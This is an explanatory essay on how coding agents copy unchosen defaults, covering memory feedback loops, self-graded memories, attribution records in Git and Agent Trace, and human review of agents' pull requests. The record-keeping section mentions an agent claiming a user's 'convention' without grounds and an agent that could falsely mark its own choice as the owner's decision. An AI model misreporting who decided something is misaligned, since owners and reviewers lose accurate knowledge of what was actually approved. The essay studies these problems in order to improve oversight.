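If agents ignored existing code, as the objection assumes, *f(s)* would be the same number for every share *s*. The project's share would drift towards that number, and the first few files would have no lasting effect.

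If each agent copied one existing file picked at random, *f(s)* would equal *s*, and the pattern would have no tendency to spread or decline. Luck in the first few files would largely decide the outcome. A project that started with one flat and one wrapped endpoint would be equally likely to end up with any mixture of the two. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

Agents might also follow the majority more closely than that, so that *f(s)* is above *s* for common patterns and below it for rare ones. Whichever option got ahead would then tend to take over. This is the strongest form of entrenchment, because the more common option becomes more common without anyone having a reason to prefer it.

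Because of the division by *n + 1*, earlier files can change the share more than later ones in all three cases. A fourth file can change it by up to 25 percentage points, and a hundredth by at most one.

### What the published counts suggest

The following calculations use the counts published by Zhu and colleagues, who did not report these results or fit a model like this. Here *s* is the share among the three task files, because agents mostly ignored the project files when the two groups of files conflicted.

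Adoption rose with each additional task file that used the option, so it depended on the share. This rules out one version of the objection, that agents ignore the code.

In five of the choices, the changed files used an option that agents avoid by default. Agents copied it in 47 of 299 runs (16 percent) when one file in three had it, and in 132 of 300 (44 percent) when two did. Both rates are below the option's share of the files (33 and 67 percent), so it would tend to decline over repeated runs. For labels, the changed files used the default. Agents copied it in 27 of 60 runs (45 percent) when one file had it and in 43 of 60 (72 percent) when two did, both above its share. These totals are consistent with mixed code drifting towards the default.

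The individual choices are less regular. If agents copied one of the three task files at random, they would adopt the option in about 20 of 60 runs when one file had it and about 40 of 60 when two did.

| Choice | Option in the changed files | Adopted with one file in three | Adopted with two files in three | Average drift in mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response format | `data` wrapper | 0 of 60 | 4 of 60 | towards the default |
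| True/false field | `is_completed` | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | towards the default |
| Field names | `projectId` | 7 of 60 | 36 of 60 | towards the default |
| Identifier | text | 13 of 59 | 49 of 60 | towards the majority |
| Missing item | central handler | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 | away from the default |
| Choosing a label | lookup table (the default) | 27 of 60 | 43 of 60 | towards the default |

The drift is strong only for response formats and true/false fields. Agents copied the default for labels and the central handler for missing items at almost identical rates. Because the central handler is not the default, the label counts are weak evidence that agents favour their default. The contrast between default and non-default options is also weak because labels are the only choice for which the changed files used the default.

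Suppose the owner of the API converts two of her three task endpoints to wrapped responses, and agents then add three more endpoints. If adoption rises evenly between the measured points, the model predicts about an 89 percent chance that all three new endpoints will return flat responses. Only two of the project's six endpoints would then be wrapped, and wrappers would look like the exception.

She would do better to convert all three. When every existing endpoint in the experiment had a wrapper, agents added one to the new endpoint in all 60 runs, so uniform code can stay uniform even when it contradicts the default. Agents followed the wrapper convention less consistently in the four open-source projects. When the local endpoints used wrappers, GPT-6 Sol used one in 94 of 105 successful runs and Sonnet 4.6 in only 54 of 105. New flat endpoints would therefore gradually appear in a project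 that uses wrappers, whereas no agent added a wrapper where the local endpoints were flat.

These forecasts depend on measurements at only four shares in one small repository. The researchers changed the number of files and their location together, and the location alone sometimes decided the result. The forecasts also depend on which endpoints *s* counts. If *s* is the share among all six endpoints, two changed files are only a third of the code, so an adoption rate of 44 percent would mean that the non-default option was spreading.

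The biggest gap is that no run built on an earlier run's output. In a real project, the new endpoint would stay in the code and might influence the next run more or less than the researchers' planted files did. Ma and colleagues did let code accumulate over five tasks, but they tracked duplicated functions, not formats or names.

### Agents that learn from their own records

Researchers have run complete loops with agents' memories, where each run's output becomes material for later runs. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) were the first to describe what they call *experience-following*, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too.

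The researchers studied three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four records of similar tasks from its memory and used them as examples. The researchers varied which finished runs each agent added to that memory.

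| Runs added to memory | Success on hospital records | Success on driving | Success on network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the tasks, an agent that saved everything did clearly worse than one that saved nothing. To see whether errors in the stored examples were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Agents that used their own unfiltered output fell further behind this error-free version as they completed more tasks. Agents with strictly filtered memories started behind it but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

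The same feedback can therefore help or harm, depending on what enters the memory. Deleting entries had mixed effects for a similar reason. When the researchers used the correct answers to identify and remove examples that had led to poor results, success on network attacks rose from 63 to 68 percent. When they relied on a language model's judgments instead, success fell from 61 to 53 percent. Removing entries that agents rarely retrieved, much as Copilot drops unused ones, saved a lot of space and usually changed success by less than two points.

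None of these filters would stop a default from entering the memory. A flat endpoint works, so it would pass even the strict check, and later runs would retrieve it as a good example.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, examine memories that contain both general rules and records of past runs. They describe a process they call *error reproduction*. An agent derives a faulty rule from its records and stores it, and the rule influences a later run. When a model derives new rules from the record of that run, it may arrive at the faulty rule again.

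Deleting the rule doesn't remove the records of runs that followed it, so the rule can return. The same could happen with the API if the owner deletes the note "this project uses flat responses" but leaves the endpoints unchanged. The next run that summarises the code could see the flat responses there and write the note again.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose *Anti-Persistence*. The agent keeps records of what it did and whether it succeeded, but no general rules. For each new task, it either uses similar records directly or has a model write guidance from them, which it discards after the task.

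They compared this design with three others on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, using three open models. In each of ten rounds, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memories. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on separate tasks.

After the last round, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that stored only records, 49.0 percent for those that stored only rules, and 49.3 percent for those that stored both. Agents without stored experience averaged about 41 percent, so even storing only rules helped on average.

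A more direct comparison used two versions of the agent that both wrote guidance for the current task, but one stored it for later tasks and the other discarded it. The version that discarded it did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. With the Llama 4 Scout model, the agent succeeded on 54.7 percent of household chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 percent when it kept it.

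This supports the view that general statements can do harm outside the situation that produced them. It doesn't prove that errors led to more errors. To look for evidence of that, Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. They also traced which earlier rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records used to write each new rule. In most of the six settings they examined, a rule was more likely to be flagged if at least one of those earlier rules was. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, and the published figures don't include the group sizes. The researchers don't claim to have proven a cause or that decline is inevitable.

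Another test measured the immediate effect of correct and incorrect rules on 30 tasks in a simulated set of apps. The success rate was 23 percent without rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with incorrect ones. An agent that stores no general rules avoids the small loss from incorrect rules but also gives up the larger gain from correct ones. Likewise, a coding agent that never recorded a project's conventions couldn't invent one, but it would also forget the conventions the project's owner had really chosen.

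Under Anti-Persistence, the agent discards the guidance but keeps a record that the guidance has already influenced, and a later run may learn from that record. For the API, this would mean deleting every note but keeping all the code, which agents can still copy from.

### Agents that grade their own memories

Some memory systems also store a score with each record, so that agents can reuse what worked. Outside benchmarks, there is often no answer key, so the agent or another model assigns the score. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting fault, which it calls the *Echo Gap*.

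Let *U* be the true usefulness of a record, with *U* = 0 for a wrong answer. Let *b* be the amount by which the agent's grade exceeds *U*, and *n* the number of times the agent reuses the record. The Echo Gap has two conditions:

E[b | U = 0] > 0

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The first condition means that wrong answers get grades that are too high on average. The second means that, among wrong answers, the agent tends to reuse the most overrated ones most. Grading errors alone would only make the scores inaccurate, but here they also give the mistakes more influence.

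Asadolahi and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be. In one version of their model, the agent retrieves a record with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the stored score and a lower *T* makes the agent favour high scores more strongly. If *T* is 0.5 and 10 of 100 records are wrong, the wrong records account for about 1.5 percent of retrievals when they score 0 and the right ones score 1. If overgrading gives the wrong records a score of 1 as well, they account for 10 percent, almost seven times as much.

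An agent that retrieves records only by similarity can still give an overrated mistake too much influence if it then sees the records' scores and relies more on the high-scoring ones.

Checking the scores a second time doesn't necessarily correct them. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that, in their model, a check can correct the scores only if its errors don't follow the same pattern as the original grades. They report that regrading by a stronger model or one from another family did not meet this condition in the memories they studied.

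Their correction method lowers the scores of suspect records without access to the right answers. On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries, agents using the method were 56.9 percent accurate. The same type of agent was 54.0 percent accurate with memories it graded itself, despite their inflated scores, and 52.4 percent accurate without memory.

These results apply to the API only by analogy, because all three memory studies measured errors in tasks with a right answer. An agent can be wrong about the owner's preferences without failing any task. If it relies on the memory "the user prefers flat JSON", it will produce a working endpoint and may then give that memory a good grade. If a second model with the same default reviews the work, its approval is weak evidence of what the owner wants.

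This difference makes false preferences harder to correct than the errors in these studies, because no failed task will reveal them. So the lower success rates also don't measure how much a false preference would harm the owner.

### How long flaws in AI-written code survive

A default has more chances to spread the longer it stays in a project. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) in which an AI coding assistant left an identifiable trace. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub repositories, each with at least 100 stars.

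The researchers checked the files before and after each commit with programs that search source code for likely faults. They attributed 484,366 new issues to these commits. About 89 percent were "code smells", weaknesses such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The rest were likely bugs and security risks.

They then looked for the issues in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7 percent) were still there.

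| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the older groups would have far fewer left. The similar percentages suggest that most issues either disappear early or stay for a long time. But the groups come from different periods, with different projects and assistants, so the comparison can't establish this.

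Individual cases vary just as much. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In another, a call that used an undefined variable lasted 42 days. In December 2024, an assistant added a web request without a time limit to a third project, and the request was still in the latest version Liu and colleagues examined.

Later AI commits also fix some existing weaknesses. The commits in the study fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

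The 22.7 percent figure measures the survival of flaws, not of AI-written code as a whole. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with code that people wrote alone, because many developers use AI without leaving a trace. A flaw counts as gone even if someone deleted the whole file. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic method had correctly classified about 85 percent of issues as surviving or not.

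The study did not measure whether later runs copied the flaws that remained. It also covered only patterns that a program can recognise as likely faults, which developers and their agents have a reason to fix. A flat response is not a fault, and these programs have no general rule against it, so the owner's endpoints could easily outlast the average flaw. Nobody seems to have measured how long such harmless-looking defaults survive.

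## Recording which agent or person made each choice

If the flat endpoints are still in the project next year, the owner may wonder where the format came from. She would probably look in Git, the version control system that most software projects use to track changes to their files. Git can show when each line changed and under whose name, but it has no field for who chose the format. When agents do the work, the name is often misleading as well.

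### What Git records

Every Git commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies someone else's work. Git takes both names from settings on the computer without verifying them, so an agent running on the owner's laptop will commit under her name unless someone has configured it differently. `git blame`, which lists the last commit to change each line, would then show the owner as the author of the flat endpoints.

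Many coding agents add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message, but the line is optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code's users can replace it with any text and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets users and administrators turn it off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming GitHub's Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases.

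Even when a commit has a co-author line, the line applies to the whole commit and doesn't identify which parts the agent wrote. *ADR 0005*, a small software project's record of a design decision, rejects co-author lines for recording an agent's involvement because they treat the use of a tool as authorship. It proposes separate fields that describe how the code was produced.

### An audit of a project that agents wrote

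The markers can miss most of an agent's work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines and made every commit. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published proof and checked the final theorem. Because the true authorship is known, which is rare, Git's records can be checked against it.

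Lu and colleagues examined the author field and the co-author lines of all 2,778 commits.

| How Git attributes the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To an account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| To a person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| To a person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Only 788 commits, or 28.4 percent, carried any agent marker, mainly because agents in the early months ran in the developers' own terminals and used whatever Git identity was set up there. The team added separate agent accounts and co-author lines only later.

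The same thing happened in code reviews, where agents posted 782 of the 790 replies to comments on particular lines of code under developers' accounts. This could mislead a later agent more than a wrong name on a commit would, because when a reply under a developer's name defends a choice, it looks as if the developer considered and approved that choice.

This is an extreme case, and the 28.4 percent figure doesn't generalize to other projects. A team could avoid most of the problem by configuring its agents properly at the start. But the owner of a small API is unlikely to think of this before the first run, when many of the project's defaults enter the code.

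### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for more precise records, which any tool can write or read. It does not specify where to store the records. The table lists the format's main fields, with invented values for the first flat endpoint.

| Field | Contents | Required? | Value for the flat endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | version of the format, a unique identifier, time of the record | yes | a time on the day of the first run |
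| `vcs` | version control system and revision | no | Git, with the commit's identifier |
| `tool` | name and version of the coding tool | no | the owner's coding agent |
| `path` | file that changed | yes | `routes/get_task.py` |
| `ranges` | first and last line of each passage | yes | lines 12 to 18 |
| `content_hash` | a short code computed from the passage's text | no | a string of characters |
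| `contributor` | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and for AI the model | no | `ai`, with the model's name |
| `url` | link to the conversation that produced the code | no | a link to the first run |
| `related` | links to other material, such as the prompt | no | a link to the owner's request |
| `metadata` | anything else a tool wants to store | no | empty |

To find who contributed a line, a tool uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, finds the trace for that commit and file, and then finds the range that includes the line. The format can record different contributors for different passages in one file, so it is much more exact than a co-author line.

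For the API, the most useful field is the link to the conversation, where the owner or a later agent would see that the request never mentioned a response format. But the link is optional, and it works only as long as someone keeps the conversation. A later agent would also have to open it and notice something missing from a long transcript, which is harder than finding a stated decision.

Cursor says the format doesn't try to track legal ownership or the training data behind a model's output, judge the quality of the code, or require a particular interface. This list doesn't mention recording who made a choice, and the format has no field for it. A tool could store that information under `metadata`, but other tools wouldn't be built to look for it there.

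The format is still a draft, and some details are inconsistent. For example, the formal rules require a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but the published sample records use 0.1.0 and would fail validation.

### Who uses it

Cognition, which makes coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the format's supporters in its post *Agent Trace* (2026). In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated the format "Assess", meaning that teams should look into it, and reported early signs of adoption in Cline, OpenCode and Git AI. Neither source reports how many projects keep such records.

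Cognition hopes that both agents and people will read the traces, and predicts that this will make the agents "a lot smarter". It bases the prediction on gains that models made when they could see their own earlier reasoning, not on a test of Agent Trace. Easier access to old conversations could weaken or strengthen the loop. An agent that reads the first run's transcript may learn that the owner never chose the format, or it may find the first run's reasons for flat objects and treat them as another reason to follow the convention.

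### Git AI

Git AI, a free extension for Git, is one tool that keeps this kind of record. The coding agent reports the lines it has just written, and the extension adds them to a running log; it doesn't try to detect AI-written code. When someone commits the code, the extension attaches the log to the commit as a Git note, which is text stored alongside a commit without changing it. Its own version of `git blame` then shows the agent, model and session behind each line. After each commit, the extension also shows the shares that came from the person, the AI and both, which are 6, 92 and 2 percent in the documentation's example.

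This is more reliable than a guess, but it works only if the report arrives. According to Git AI's release notes, new versions of Copilot's command-line tool, Codex's desktop app and Cursor had each "silently left AI edits untracked" because they had changed the names or formats of their tools. The developers have fixed these cases, but the next change could cause another gap. The extension also counts anything that changes between an agent's edits as the person's work, so an endpoint that the owner copies from a chatbot in her browser will appear as hers.

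These notes are on a page titled "Git AI is now part of OpenAI". If that is right, OpenAI makes one of the agents and also runs a tool that records what its competitors' agents write, which makes an open format more important.

### How edits, merges and copies break the records

A record refers to particular lines in a particular commit, and both change constantly. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1 percent of those merged were first revised, with changes that included bug fixes and adjustments to the project's conventions.

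If the owner corrects a typo in a flat endpoint that an agent wrote, `git blame` will point to her commit for that line. The content hash will no longer match the passage either, because changing even one character changes the hash. If the tool detects that both she and an agent worked on the passage, it can label it `mixed`. But Cursor uses that label both for AI output that a person edited and for a person's code that an AI edited. The label would be the same if the owner had written the endpoint, and so chosen the format, and the agent had only corrected a typo.

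Teams often *squash* their work before merging it, combining several commits into one. The new commit has a new identifier, so records that refer to the old identifiers no longer match the commits in the project's history. *Rebasing*, which moves commits onto a newer version of the project, has the same effect. Cursor leaves both problems to the tools that implement the format. After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order and matches their contents to the earlier records. When commits are squashed, it merges their records into one.

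Even an accurate record of who wrote each line doesn't show where a copied choice came from. When the third run writes another flat endpoint modeled on the first run's code, every line is new, so the record correctly names the third run as the author but doesn't link the format to the first run. The owner could look up ten flat endpoints, see that each came from a different session, and conclude that ten agents had independently judged the format to be right for her project. She could trace the choice to its origin only if each run also recorded which existing code it followed.

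### Guessing the author afterwards

Most existing code has no detailed records, so people sometimes try to infer who wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could establish who was right.

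*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tests whether a classifier can identify which of five agents wrote a pull request. The dataset has 33,580 pull requests, each described by 41 measurements, such as commit message length, number of files changed and density of code comments. Ghaleb trained the classifier on four fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set.

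The classifier achieved an F1 score of 97.2 percent. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pull requests assigned to an agent that came from it, and recall is the share of that agent's pull requests that the classifier found. The 97.2 percent is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex accounted for 65 percent of them. For Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, recall was 57 percent and F1 67 percent. If all five agents counted equally, the average would be about 89 percent.

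A more basic limitation is that every pull request in the test came from an agent. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the method to flag undisclosed AI work, but the classifier assigns every pull request to one of five agents, so it can't identify one written by a person.

Horikawa and colleagues attempted that harder task. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects and labelled a commit as an agent's if it carried a recognised marker. They then removed the markers and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's, testing them only on projects not used for training.

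The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. But agents had made only 5.9 percent of the commits in the test, so there were many more chances for false alarms than for correct detections. The most precise detector had a precision of 33 percent and a recall of 50 percent. In a typical set of 1,000 commits, 59 would be by agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, and about 29 of those would be by agents.

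Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a commit counted as "human" in this study whenever it had no recognised marker. By that rule, all 1,990 unmarked commits in the Lean project would count as human.

Commit messages provided most of the signal for telling Claude Code's commits from people's. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had a median length of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. A detector given only the code reached an AUC of 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size and message length from the same project and month, the AUC of their main detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543. An owner who tells her agent to keep commit messages short might therefore unintentionally remove most of the evidence that the agent made the commits.

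The detectors also did poorly on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the best method from the main test had an AUC of only 0.524 on Claude Code's commits. Performance also varied over time. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 on Copilot's commits the following month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The drop came when fewer of Copilot's commits contained its usual template text.

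Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such scores can help decide which commits to review first but can't replace a record made at the time. The scores would be of little use for the API. They might indicate that an agent probably wrote a flat endpoint, but not whether the owner had asked for it, which is the information a later run needs.

### Memory entries that keep their source

Memory entries need a record of their origin even more than code does, because an entry such as "the user prefers flat JSON" is a claim about a person. Copilot's memory entries cite lines of code, which can show what the code does but not what anyone wanted. Two recent designs instead link each entry to the conversation it came from.

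Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, start from the problem that most systems store everything as the same kind of text. What a user said, what a model inferred and what merely helps with searching can then become impossible to distinguish. They call this *provenance-role collapse*. Their system, MEMIR, divides memory into three main types: verbatim passages from the conversation, cues such as names and dates that help find them, and claims. Only claims count as facts, and each claim or cue *x* has to meet a condition:

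∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Here *S* is the set of stored passages and sup(*x*) is the set of passages that support *x*. The condition requires every claim to have at least one supporting passage, and support can come only from the original conversation, not from other claims. Under this condition, MEMIR would need to find support for "the user prefers flat JSON" in the conversation, and the earlier summary "the project returns flat JSON" would not be enough.

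The researchers tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations. Using GPT-4.1-mini, it averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the next best system averaged 40.7. The gap was larger on questions about contradictory statements, where MEMIR scored 32.3 and the next best system scored 20.6. These scores are still low. The systems also differ in how they search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source links contributed.

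Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system based on a similar principle, "evidence before belief". Eywa first saves the original message with its speaker, time and text, and never rewrites it. Simple rules then mark details such as dates, amounts and names, as well as decisions, corrections, approvals and rejections. Only after that does a language model propose facts to remember. In slightly simplified notation, Eywa accepts a proposed fact *f* only if it passes four checks:

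V(f) = V_support(f) ∧ V_hard(f) ∧ V_subject(f) ∧ V_act(f)

A proposed fact must pass four checks before it is accepted. The first requires the fact to share enough wording with its source. The second compares exact values, such as dates and amounts, and the third looks for the person or thing the fact is about. The fourth makes sure that words like "not" and "maybe" haven't been dropped. In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the wording didn't match the source or the model had invented a value. Each accepted fact keeps a link to the original message.

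This would help with the first rewrite in the API example, which drops the speaker and the reason from "the request didn't specify a format, so I returned flat JSON." The stored message would still show that the agent said it. Eywa also distinguishes an assistant's proposal from a user's decision, a distinction that the second rewrite removes.

But an accurate source link can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Joshi acknowledges that provenance "establishes source support, not external truth". If a user says something false or sarcastic, Eywa can show where the statement came from but not whether it is true. A link also does not establish what a message approved. As with the quotes that Copilot stores, a system could link "the user prefers flat JSON" to the owner's "looks good, thanks", when she only meant that the endpoint worked. MEMIR's condition would not prevent this, because it requires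 a supporting passage but lets a language model judge what the passage supports.

The main benchmarks for both systems measure how well the systems answer questions about past conversations. They don't show how often either system would save a preference the user never had.

### Authorship is not endorsement

Even a correct, permanent record of who wrote each line could leave out the owner's wishes, because the person or agent that writes a line is not always the one that chose what it should do.

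| How the flat format got into the code | Likely label | Who chose the format |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for an endpoint, and the agent uses its default | `ai` | the agent |
| The owner compares both formats and tells the agent to use flat objects | `ai` | the owner |
| The owner pastes an endpoint from a chatbot without looking at the format | `human` | the chatbot |
| The owner compares both formats and writes the endpoint herself | `human` | the owner |

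The label matches the source of the choice only in the first and last cases. The earlier calculations, which used invented numbers, showed that files the owner wrote can be strong evidence of her preference, while an agent's defaults are no evidence of it. A reader who applied this to the labels in the other two cases would ignore a decision she had dictated and treat a chatbot's default as her own choice.

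As agents write more of the code, the second case will become more common and the label less informative. In the Lean project, a perfect record would mark every line as `ai`, even though people made some of the most important decisions. For example, the published theorem included the condition *k* ≥ *md*, but one step of the proof only works if *k* ≥ 400*md*. In such cases, the project's procedure required a human supervisor to decide whether to correct the paper or the Lean code, and an agent then carried out the decision. A record of who wrote each line wouldn't distinguish this condition from thousands of details that no person considered.

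A separate set of 25 "gap notes" does distinguish it. The notes describe the claim in the paper, the problem, the proposed correction and its consequences for other results. The procedure also kept approved corrections apart from temporary assumptions that agents had made to get past a difficult step. A later agent could therefore tell which departures from the paper were approved, even though agents had written all of them.

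*Predicate Specification* (2026), a little-known draft from May, defines a record that links each AI-written commit to its model, the instructions the agent worked under and whether a human approved the result. This is closer to what the API needs, but a commit is too large a unit for recording approval. The owner approved the commit with the first endpoint because her tasks displayed correctly, so its record would show human approval. An agent in a later run could take that as approval of the flat format, which she had never noticed.

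### The smallest record that would help

For the API, four short fields would be enough:

```
choice:     endpoints return flat objects, without a data wrapper
written by: agent, first run
decided by: agent; the owner was not asked
reason:     the request named no format, and flat is simplest for one task
```

The first field names the specific choice, so that approval of a whole commit can't be taken as approval of every choice in it. The second records authorship, as Agent Trace and Git AI already do. It would help the owner find the original session, but a later agent wouldn't need it. The third prevents the mistake in the example, since an agent that had read it would have no grounds to write "in line with your convention". The fourth shows when the choice should be reconsidered. In the example, flat objects were simplest for one task, but the third run was working on a list with a total.

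If the owner then decided on wrappers, the new record might read:

```
choice:     endpoints return objects inside a data wrapper
written by: agent, fourth run
decided by: owner, in her request of 12 October
reason:     the phone app needs the total next to the tasks
```

An agent wrote the code both before and after the only real decision anyone made about the format, so a record of authorship alone would look almost the same in both cases.

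The third field needs a safeguard against false entries, because an agent will usually fill it in. In the permission tests by Cerruti and colleagues, models created permissions from logs of an agent's own actions, and a model could just as easily enter "owner" after a friendly reply. An agent should therefore name the owner only if it can point to words in which she addressed that choice. For older code, "unknown" will often be the only honest entry, but it is still useful because the agent on the next run can see that it shouldn't assume a decision.

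It doesn't make sense to keep such a record for every choice either, because an agent makes far too many for anyone to read them all. The record is worth the effort only for choices that would be hard to reverse, such as the response format.

The experiments on precedent didn't vary who had supposedly written the code, so it is unclear how much such a record would change agents' behavior. In Kwon's tests of memory entries, a warning that nobody had verified a claim influenced the models far more than naming its source did. If coding agents react similarly, "written by an agent" may have little effect and "the owner was not asked" much more. That would be a reason to put the third field first, or to keep only that field if space is short.

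## Human review, corrections and written decisions

A record can show that nobody chose the flat format, but someone still has to read it and choose a format. The obvious time to do this is during code review, when a person reads a proposed change before it enters a project's main version.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four goals of review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, spreading knowledge within a team, and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. A copied default can pass review on the first two. The tenth flat endpoint in the task API works and looks like the other nine. A reviewer is more likely to object to a wrapped endpoint, because it would break the pattern. Review can therefore reinforce the copied default.

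Reviewers also work mainly from the *diff*, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. The diff shows that an endpoint returns a flat object but not whether anyone wanted one. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at a financial software startup about reviewing agents' work. Both said that review had mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff. The sample is very small, but the finding fits this problem well. To test the API this way, a reviewer would need to know the owner's plan for a phone app, which may not be written down.

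### Redundant code and friendly reviewers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for a related problem that reviewers might miss, which is new code that repeats what a project already has. They examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, and used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They then scored each pull request by its most repetitive new function:

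score = max over new functions *f* of [ max over existing functions *g* of cos(v(*f*), v(*g*)) ]

Here *v(f)* is the vector for function *f*, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. A score near 1 means at least one new function does almost the same thing as an existing one. The score excludes functions that were only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

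The score uses the single highest similarity, so a pull request that adds many functions has more chances to score high. The result also comes from one project, but it is consistent with the experiment by Ma and colleagues, which found duplicated functions.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on the review comments in a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers suggest that reviewers check that the code works but overlook whether it repeats existing code.

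Their data can't confirm this, because they didn't test whether the redundant pull requests were the ones that got the friendly comments. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a program.

### How often people review agents' work

Many pull requests by agents get no visible human attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from agents, and 16 percent had some human participation. Silent approvals counted as no review, so people may have looked at more pull requests than these figures suggest.

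The low rate partly reflects which projects were in the sample. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost identical, at 30.1 and 30.8 percent. But about 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent.

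| Measure | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without human review, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
| Only the author took part in the review | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person took part | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people took part | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| Median time to merge, early 2026 | 2 to 3 hours | about 8 hours |

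The three rows on who took part are averages across projects for the whole period, so they don't add up with the first row. The "author" of an agent's pull request is usually the person who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this person could count as either an independent reviewer of the agent's work or someone reviewing their own work, and that the choice reverses the conclusion about whether independent review has declined.

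A second person is probably better at finding hidden defects. The person who started the agent may be the best available reviewer for unstated preferences, because they are often the one who delegated the task. Only the owner of the API can say which format she wants, and she can do so only if she notices there is a choice.

In projects that merged some work without review, people merged 41 percent of agents' refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. Skipping review of refactoring may be a sensible way to save time, but tidying up can also introduce a convention, as it did in the run that wrote "this project uses flat responses".

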